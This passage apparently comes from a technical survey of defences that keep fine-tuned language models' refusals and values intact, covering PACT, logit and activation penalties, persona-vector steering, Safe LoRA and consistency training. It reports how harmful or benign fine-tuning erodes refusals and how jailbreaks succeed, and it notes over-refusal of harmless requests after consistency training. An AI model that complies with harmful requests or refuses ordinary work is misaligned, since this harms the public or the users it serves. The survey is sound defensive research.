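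Bansal and Sanghavi propose a third option, in which the model writes the anchoring text itself. They gave it only the marker that begins a text, collected what it wrote, and trained on that text alongside the task data. For OLMo-1B, this preserved earlier abilities better than replaying some of the model's actual pretraining data, but they did not test whether it preserved values. One of their samples from OLMo-1B is a passage about the coronavirus pandemic. Text like that seldom calls for a refusal or a moral judgement, so the penalty would do little to directly preserve how the model handles either.

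Anchoring on separate prompts largely removes the conflict with the task, but developers then have to choose prompts that cover the values they want to preserve. A set of only harmful requests would mostly fail to cover honesty or compassion, for the same reason that a replay buffer of refusals does.

### PACT

Anchoring on the task's own data also has a weakness when some of that data is harmful, because the reference model reads the harmful answer up to each position and, after several words of compliance, it too predicts more compliance. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, designed PACT (preserving safety alignment via constrained tokens) to address this problem. They had found that an ordinary KL penalty either failed to preserve refusals or, at higher strength, prevented the model from learning the task.

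PACT first picks out about 50 tokens associated with safe answers. Wang and colleagues had the aligned model answer harmful questions, then ran both that model and its pretrained predecessor over the answers. For each token v, they calculated d(v), the average amount by which the aligned model gave v a higher probability than the pretrained model did. The top ten for Qwen2.5-7B include "I", "cannot" and "Such", but also "or" and a comma. To check that these tokens matter, they raised the tokens' scores while the pretrained model generated answers. The attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas it was 35.0% when they gave random tokens the same boost.

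The penalty then applies only to this set. At each position in a training answer, PACT weights the reference model's probabilities by d(v) and rescales them to sum to one:

$$\tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{v'} p_{\text{ref}}(v')\,d(v')}$$

The method takes the KL divergence from the reference model's weighted token distribution to the tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens, multiplies it by 3, and adds it to the task loss. Because only the reference model's probabilities are weighted, the penalty is above zero even if the tuned model hasn't changed. It pushes the model past its old behaviour, towards the tokens most typical of safe answers.

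The last step deals with the harmful context by running PACT's reference model a second time without the user's prompt, on only the answer so far, and blending the two sets of scores. The second set gets more weight when the tuned model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of lost confidence in refusing. The blend fades later in the answer because refusals usually show in the first five to ten tokens.

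The main tests used LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 10% of them unsafe. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's task accuracy and then its attack success rate on the HarmBench test, both in percent. Constrained SFT limits changes mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict the weight updates, guided by the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | News topics |
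|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 / 44.5 | 92.6 / 95.0 | 91.1 / 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 / 48.0 | 95.4 / 93.5 | 89.1 / 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

PACT was the safest method on all three tasks, but it lost about three points of accuracy on sentiment and less than one on the others. On mathematics, it also held attack success to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 4% for Llama-3.2-1B and 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 77% to 87% under ordinary fine-tuning. These three models lost at most 2.2 points of accuracy.

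The choice of tokens explains less of the protection than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Also removing the user's prompt from the reference model's context lowered it to 10.5%. Most of the protection seems to come from this last change, though the order of the additions could affect these figures.

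PACT defends against poisoned data but helps less when the data is harmless. With no unsafe examples in the news data, ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0%, but accuracy was 88.6% instead of 90.9%. Training also took 1.6 times as long and used 1.8 times the memory. Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is an important gap because PACT pushes the model towards phrases like "I cannot".

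### Safety token regularization

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, constrain even fewer tokens, and choose them by hand. They looked at the stock phrases in which aligned models refuse and took three words from them: "I", "cannot" and "can't". During fine-tuning, they run the original model and the tuned model over each training example and compare the logits of the chosen tokens at every position. The penalty is the squared difference:

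$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{ref}}_{t,k} - \ell^{\text{tuned}}_{t,k}\right)^2$$

Here ℓ is the logit of safety token k at position t. This penalty is simpler than a KL penalty but looser, because a token's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others. For example, "cannot" can keep its old logit and still become unlikely if the logit for "Sure" rises.

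The tests used Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each trained for one pass through the Alpaca instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after training with rank-32 adapters. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately, and SaLoRA is a variant designed to preserve safety.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
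| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| LoRA | 31.7 | 14.5 |
| DoRA | 25.3 | 9.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5 | 6.7 |
| SaLoRA | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Penalty on "I" | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Penalty on "cannot" | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Unlike the main PACT results, these results come from harmless data, and constraining a single word prevented nearly all the damage. The method also worked on PureBad, a set of 100 openly harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA training on PureBad raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from zero to 62.3%, while adding the penalty kept it at zero.

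To check usefulness, Bach and Tran fine-tuned Llama 2 on 15,000 commonsense questions and averaged its accuracy over eight tests. With rank-16 add-ons, the penalised model scored 67.8%, LoRA 66.8% and DoRA 68.3%. With rank 64, the scores were 70.8%, 54.8% and 48.6%. The penalty didn't prevent learning here, but its large lead at rank 64 may only mean that the LoRA and DoRA runs were unstable. No method's attack success rate exceeded 0.19% on this data, so the comparison provides little evidence about safety.

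Penalising changes to randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer on Alpaca, which complicates the explanation. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, boosting random tokens as the model wrote had no such effect. Holding any token's logit steady may limit how far the weights move in general, in which case the choice of "I" and "cannot" would matter less than it seems to.

### Unwanted stability

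The main objection to KL anchoring is that it penalises good and bad changes alike. Kaczér and colleagues raise this objection and tested it by having a model simplify algebra with the meanings of the operator symbols swapped. Accuracy was 30% to 38% without the penalty and at most 1% with it. Elcock and colleagues' results show the same problem for values. Ordinary fine-tuning improved about as many of their scores as it worsened, and a stronger penalty tended to reverse the improvements along with the declines.

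The algebra task is an extreme case, because the right answer contradicts what the model already knows. When Kaczér and colleagues taught the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. The blending formula above suggests that the model should still have been able to learn the new algebra with their penalty weight of 0.1, so the direction or scaling of the penalty may partly explain the poor algebra result.

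Trainers can vary the penalty over time. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) keep its weight at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then reduce it steadily to zero. They call this liminal training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions to English mathematics problems that a teacher model had written in French, aiming to teach it the mathematics but not the French.

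| Penalty | Replies in French (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

An early penalty kept the model answering in English and still allowed most of the gain in mathematics. The French figures are averages over the whole of training, so they make a late penalty look worse by including the period before it started, but accuracy was also better with an early penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why starting early works. They also tried to transmit misalignment in a similar way and could not do so reliably, so nobody yet knows whether an early penalty protects safety.

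The second objection is that the penalty preserves the reference model's faults. Bach and Tran acknowledge that their method ties a fine-tuned model to its predecessor's safety behaviour, which makes it harder to meet new requirements. A developer can correct a known fault before using the model as the reference, but the penalty still preserves faults that nobody has noticed, along with the unnamed good habits.

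## Holding the model's internal representations in place

Unlike KL anchoring, which constrains a model's outputs, representation regularisation constrains the activations that produce them. The argument for it is that a model may rely on the same internal state to refuse requests for a bomb recipe and a forged prescription. If so, a penalty that preserves this state on one prompt should also protect the model's behaviour on the other, even if the penalty was never applied to that prompt.

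Research on models' internals gives this idea some support. In experiments described by Anthropic, researchers prompted three open models to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the activations for each. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant persona. A model rarely complied with harmful requests when its activations were near the assistant end of this dimension, but sometimes did when they were far from it. Keeping activations within their normal range on this dimension about halved harmful responses to jailbreaks, with no loss on capability tests. The experiments did not change the models' weights, but they suggest that a single internal quantity can affect behaviour across many kinds of harm.

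### Activations and the residual stream

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Each layer computes something from the token's list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. This running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that most of the methods below are meant to protect. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every possible next token.

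Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. To find the direction for some behaviour, they usually average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. The dot product r·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction r of length one.

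### LDIFS

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed LDIFS (ℓ₂ distance in feature space), which penalises changes to the activations in every direction equally. For N training examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LDIFS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right\rVert_2^2$$

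where Φ(x) joins the activations from several layers into one long list. A penalty on changes to the weights had also reduced forgetting in their tests. But two models with very different weights can behave alike, so they expected distance between activations to be a better measure of what a model had lost.

In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ordinary training on satellite photographs lowered average accuracy on eight other image datasets by 5.7 points. Training with LDIFS raised it by 0.9 points, and accuracy on the satellite photographs was 98.5%, compared with 98.8% after ordinary training. The penalty used only satellite photographs, yet the activations for other images also stayed close to their original values. The case for representation regularisation depends on this kind of generalisation, though here it preserved knowledge and not values.

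Kaczér and colleagues applied the LDIFS penalty to every fifth layer of Qwen2.5-7B and found almost no effect on emergent misalignment. The resulting models were about as incoherent as models trained without it and learned the harmful task about as well, so the penalty may have been too weak to change much.

Another possible reason is that the penalty treats all directions equally. Suppose training moves an activation by 10 units in total, and by 2 units along a direction that controls refusal. The squared distance is 100, of which the refusal direction contributes 2² = 4. Undoing that shift entirely would reduce the penalty by only 4%, so the penalty does little to preserve refusal in particular.

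### The refusal direction and ProCon

A more precise penalty covers only the direction that matters. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, taken at the last token of the prompt. At layer l,

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(s)$$

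and researchers then scale it to length one. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that strengthening this component of the activations makes a model refuse, and that removing it makes the model comply.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed the refusal direction at several points during fine-tuning. It rotated away from its original position in all three models they tried. It changed most sharply within the first pass through the data, and it always drifted strongly in the layers near the output.

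Their method, ProCon (projection constraint), keeps the original direction fixed. Before training, it records how far the activation for each token of each training answer lies along that direction. The penalty is the change in this number, summed over all layers and tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ProCon}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\, r^{(l)}\cdot x_j^{(l)}(\theta) - r^{(l)}\cdot x_j^{(l)}(\theta_0)\right|\right]$$

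where θ₀ stands for the weights before training. Activations can move in any other direction at no cost. The penalty does not act on the rotation itself, but the refusal direction did rotate less when Du and colleagues used it.

A penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2 left task accuracy nearly unchanged, while a weight of 1 or 2 protected refusals better but lowered task accuracy. Because of this trade-off, the study also tested a strong penalty for the first few passes through the data, followed by ordinary training. This worked better than a light penalty throughout. Yanagisawa and colleagues found much the same with an early KL penalty. A further variation added 1,000 safety examples, because ordinary training data contains almost no harmful prompts and so covers only one end of the refusal direction.

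The main tests used LoRA to train on about 17,000 harmless reasoning problems and everyday instructions. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Safety examples alone | 35.3 | – | – |
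| ProCon, light throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| ProCon, strong at first | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| ProCon, light, with safety examples | 17.0 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| ProCon, strong at first, with safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

None of the ProCon versions lost more than 0.4 points of task accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On LLaMA2, combining the penalty with the safety examples worked clearly better than using either alone. On LLaMA3, the light penalty achieved little without the examples, and Du and colleagues report no result for the examples alone. A rival method reached 11.0% on that model with the same examples, so replaying them may be much of the reason ProCon reached 9.2%. Du and colleagues also don't report over-refusal, which is an important omission for a method built around refusal.

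The penalty can also fail if it covers too few layers. When Du and colleagues applied the light penalty to only the last layer of LLaMA2, attack success was 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when they applied it to every layer. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on harmless reasoning examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 10.0% to 20.3%. To prevent this, they penalised the squared shift in activations along a direction taken from the difference between refusing and complying answers to 520 harmful prompts. Penalising layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated the shift in those layers, but safety did not recover because activations in later layers still moved as far as they had without the penalty. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought harmful replies back to 10.0%.

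In the 7-billion-parameter version, five layers were enough, and the share of harmful replies fell from 25.3% to 11.3%. The two models scored 2.7 and 4.4 points lower on graduate-level science questions than they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

A penalty can also cover several safety-related patterns rather than all of the model's internal representations. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and penalises changes only in the features most closely tied to safety on harmful prompts. It also restricts the weight updates.

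### Persona vectors and preventive steering

The same subtraction yields directions for other traits. A persona vector is the direction for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination. To compute the evil vector, researchers put a set of questions to the model twice, once with a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once with a helpful one. A judge model discards the questions for which either prompt failed to produce the intended behaviour. For each of the N remaining questions, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer and take the difference:

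$$e^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(l)}_{\text{evil}}(q_i) - h^{(l)}_{\text{helpful}}(q_i)\right)$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain description of the trait is enough to automate this process. Researchers then use the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most.

Preventive steering adds the vector to the activations during training, so that h becomes h + αe, and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already shifts the activations, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce the same shift. LDIFS and ProCon instead use a penalty to hold the activations still.

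Suppose the bad answers in the training data are most probable when an activation lies 5 units along the evil direction, and the activation starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply those 5 units, and the model keeps them afterwards. If the trainers instead add the 5 units with a vector during training, the data no longer pushes the weights to supply them, and the activation returns to about 0 when they remove the vector. Adding more than 5 units would make training push the weights away from the trait. Inoculation prompting follows much the same logic but makes the shift with a prompt instead of a vector.

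This account predicts that steering away from a bad trait during training should strengthen the trait, because the weights would have to learn more of it to fit the data. In an earlier experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona, and broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. Steering of the same strength in a random direction lowered it. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

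Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventive steering in 2025. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work by Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but that this work did not evaluate refusals. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding an evil vector during supervised training cut emergent misalignment by about 97% on average. It did no harm on their benign supervised tasks, a result they describe as consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings.

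Tang and colleagues then checked the effect on refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or sycophancy, with and without the matching vector. Without the vector, the models showed the trait at rates of 89% to 100%. The table gives results, in percent, at the strongest steering they tried.

| Model and trait | Trait, with steering | Attack success, without steering | Attack success, with steering |
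|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

Steering left much of the intended trait in place in most cases. The hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests far more than it reduced hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had badly damaged refusals and steering prevented some of that damage. Still, a vector named after one trait evidently affects others, sometimes for the worse. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe prompts on a second test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

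### Learning from the Undesirable

*Learning from the Undesirable* (Nam, Kim and Jeong, 2025) trains the model so that a small "undesirable" update would barely change its activations, whereas the penalties described so far compare the model with an earlier version of itself. An undesirable update is one that makes the model worse at the task it is learning, so the method needs no examples of bad behaviour.

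At each training step, the method attaches a temporary LoRA add-on to the model and adjusts it by one small step in the direction that increases the task loss. It then runs the same text through the model with and without the add-on, and penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LfU}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\left\lVert h_{l,t} - h'_{l,t}\right\rVert_2^2$$

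Here h and h′ are the activations without and with the add-on, for T tokens and K layers. Because h comes from the current model, activations can move far over the course of training without penalty, as long as they remain stable at each step.

The clearest test of preservation used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems lowered its average score on a truthfulness test and a toxicity test from 69.9% to 67.6%. With the new objective, the average fell only to 69.0%, and accuracy in mathematics was a point higher.

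The results on refusals are more striking, but they come from using the objective before the harmful training rather than during it. Nam and colleagues used it while teaching a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, then trained the model on harmful data for five steps without it. Attack success was 5.8% on one test and 10% on another, compared with 34.8% and 55% for a model that had learned to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that a developer can make refusals more robust in advance, though five steps is a very short attack. It doesn't show that adding the objective to a customer's fine-tuning would protect refusals.

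The focus on activations may not matter much either. Applying the same idea to output probabilities gave nearly the same results after mathematics training, scoring 53.9% on mathematics and 44.9% on truthfulness and toxicity, compared with 54.2% and 45.7% for the main version. The main version also made each training step take about three times as long.

### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (2024) takes a different approach to preserving safety, in which training proceeds as usual and the protection comes afterwards. For each layer, the method compares the weights of the aligned model with those of its pretrained predecessor, and uses the difference to build a matrix C that projects an update onto the kinds of change that alignment made. Once LoRA training has produced an update ΔW, the method measures how much the projection would alter it:

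$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged, to keep more of what the model learned for the task. The threshold needs tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which applies the method to several Llama and Qwen models, tests values from 0.1 to 1.0.

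Safe LoRA adds no loss term and doesn't run a reference model during training. But because its projection is applied after training, the model can't relearn any part of the task that the projection removes. This may explain why the model lost accuracy on mathematics in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Does movement in activation space track values?

The total distance a model's activations move is a poor measure of how much its values have changed, although LDIFS is based on the assumption that the two tend to increase together. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Safety Anchor* by training a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its activations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance from the original activations stayed at about 35 units, but the share of harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless training moved the activations further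 than this. Elcock and colleagues also found that during ordinary fine-tuning, the distance kept growing even while some behaviours, such as sycophancy, partly returned to normal.

Movement tied to specific concepts is a better indicator of behavioural change. Elcock and colleagues took seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and corrigibility, and measured how far apart a model's activations were for examples and counterexamples of each. Changes in this separation correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations of 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems (the lowest), 0.81 for refusal and 0.95 for power-seeking (the highest). These figures compare checkpoints from a small number of models, so both changes may partly reflect how much training each checkpoint had received.

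The link is weaker for individual prompts. Zhu and colleagues compared each harmful prompt's shift along their safety direction with the change in the reply's harmfulness, and found correlations of 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger. In the larger model, all the layers they examined had shifted away from refusal. In the smaller model, some layers had shifted towards refusal and others away from it, so the average shift was close to zero, but harmful replies had increased by almost as much as in the larger model.

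Behaviour can also change a great deal while the direction stays the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. An honesty vector computed from the original model still worked on the retrained one, and steering with it made the retrained model more honest than the original. Checking whether the honesty direction had rotated, as Du and colleagues did for refusal, would probably have missed the misalignment.

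After their own negative result, Lu and colleagues penalised changes in the final layer's activations at the last token of eight harmful prompts. The model computes the first token of its reply from these activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with this penalty on four tasks, and 10% of the examples in the data were harmful. The model replied harmfully 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of average task performance. With one harmful prompt instead of eight, the rate stayed below 10%.

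This is good evidence that holding an internal state in place can protect behaviour on unlisted prompts, at least when they are similar harmful requests. But the model multiplies that state by a fixed matrix to get its output scores, so holding the state in place on a few prompts is almost the same as logit distillation on them. The protection may therefore come as much from anchoring the outputs as from anything specific to internal representations.

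## Training the model to agree with itself

The penalties described so far mostly compare a model with an earlier version of itself on the same prompt. A self-consistency task instead compares the model's answers to different prompts that should get the same answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for such tasks in general. In one of their examples, a model agrees both with a user who says the food additive MSG is harmful and with a user who says it is safe. Either reply can look reasonable on its own, so training that scores one reply at a time may miss the inconsistency.

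They propose a function φ that is 0 when the replies y₁ and y₂ to two related prompts are consistent and −1 when they are not. Added to a task loss, it gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\; y_2\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_2)}\left[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\right]$$

so the auxiliary loss is simply the probability that the two replies conflict. Nobody has to write the right answer.

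The hope is that a model required to give the same answer whether the user is polite, insistent or role-playing will have to base its values on something more stable than the user's manner, and that later training might be less likely to disturb this basis. But the consistency loss doesn't specify what the stable answer should be, so a model that tells every user MSG is poison has a loss of zero.

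### Giving the same answer under pressure

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025) trained Gemma and Gemini models on pairs of prompts. The "clean" prompt is a plain question or request. The "wrapped" prompt adds a cue that should not affect the response, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer or a role-play built around a harmful request.

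In the output version of the method, the model first answers each clean prompt. One pass of ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. The activation version uses no answers at all, and instead penalises the difference between the activations for the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

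Here θ₀ is the weights before training, l is the layer, and t is a token position in the text that both prompts end with. Both versions take their targets from the model before training, so they closely resemble logit distillation and LDIFS, except that the prompt is changed on one side of the comparison.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models against sycophancy (here, adopting the user's wrong answer) and against jailbreaks. The harmless requests in the last column resemble jailbreaks in style.

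| Training | Resists user's wrong answer | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Output version | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation version | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 81.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |

Gemini already resisted sycophancy fairly well. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and went from 67.8% to about 80% with either version. The output version worked far better against jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. The training data probably explains much of this over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak. Every target was therefore a refusal, as in a replay buffer with no harmless examples. They expect adding harmless requests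 to help, but didn't try it.

The advantage of training a model on its own answers instead of older ones depends on which model wrote the older answers. In the sycophancy test, they came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them cut Gemini's accuracy on MMLU from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak test, the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the model trained on them refused fewer harmless requests than the model trained on its own answers.

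All these measurements were taken immediately after consistency training. They show that a model can learn to resist a manipulative prompt, which is different from resisting further changes to its weights. No published test seems to have added this kind of objective to ordinary downstream training and then checked whether the model's values survived.

### Learning a new task in the model's own words

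The model can also write its own training answers for a new task. These replace the task's original targets, so the method doesn't add a second objective. As with replay, training on answers in the model's own style should change its weights less.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing preservation directly in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed Llama-2-7b-chat each training prompt with its reference answer and asked it to write its own version of the answer. For mathematics, they kept the rewritten answer only if it reached the right result. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on either the original or the rewritten answers. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak.

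| Training data | Plain, original | Plain, rewritten | Jailbreak, original | Jailbreak, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 99.8 | – | 88.9 | – |
| Mathematics | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Code | 96.7 | 97.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Alpaca | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly | 81.7 | 96.4 | 26.5 | 72.7 |

Rewriting also helped on the other three datasets the researchers tried, and it did little harm to task performance. Training on rewritten answers instead of the originals gave higher accuracy on the mathematics task (34.4% versus 31.9%) and slightly lower accuracy on code (18.3% versus 18.9%). This is good evidence that self-written data protects refusals, at least in one rather old model. But the researchers detected safe replies by searching for keywords, and they did not test values such as compassion or willingness to admit mistakes.

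Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have the model write new text throughout training. For each prompt x, the dataset supplies an expert's answer c. The model being trained, or student, writes an answer without seeing c. A teacher, which is a copy of the same model, has c in its prompt along with an instruction to respond in its own way, and gives its probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training then reduces

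$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\right)$$

where π_θ is the student and π the teacher. In practice, they got the best results with the opposite direction of KL divergence.

The method depends on the teacher being competent but still similar to the original model. On a task that involved choosing the right software tool, seeing the example raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, while those of a model fine-tuned on the examples were 1.26 nats away.

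Ordinary fine-tuning on science questions, tool use or medical questions lowered the average score on six older benchmarks from 65.5% to between 53.4% and 60.2%. With self-distillation, the average stayed between 64.5% and 65.4%, and the model did better on all three new tasks. The model could also learn the three tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones.

One of the six benchmarks, TruthfulQA, comes close to measuring a value. Its questions invite common misconceptions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores from 47.9% to 36.8–39.8%, while self-distillation lowered them only to 46.5–47.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure refusals.

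Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It worked less well for a 3-billion-parameter model, since small models learn less from an example in the prompt. It also did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning.

### Why on-policy data causes less forgetting

Text is on-policy when the model being trained generates it. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested how much this matters by training Llama and Qwen models in several ways on three tasks and measuring the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning used GRPO, which is on-policy. The table gives the changes in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

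| Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They explain the difference through the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised training minimises the divergence from the target answers to the model. It penalises the model for every target answer it finds unlikely, and the extra probability for those answers has to come from somewhere, possibly from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β minimises the divergence from the model to

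$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This target only reweights answers that the starting model might already have given.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the argument with a toy model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised-style training lost 12% of the overlap with the old knowledge by the time it had learned the new task, while the reinforcement-style version moved the second curve and barely changed the first. When the toy model started with a single curve, the result reversed, with supervised-style training losing 64% and the reinforcement-style version losing 70%. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the model already did.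 The argument therefore holds only if the model already has some separate behaviour close to the new task, which is plausible for a large language model but not guaranteed.

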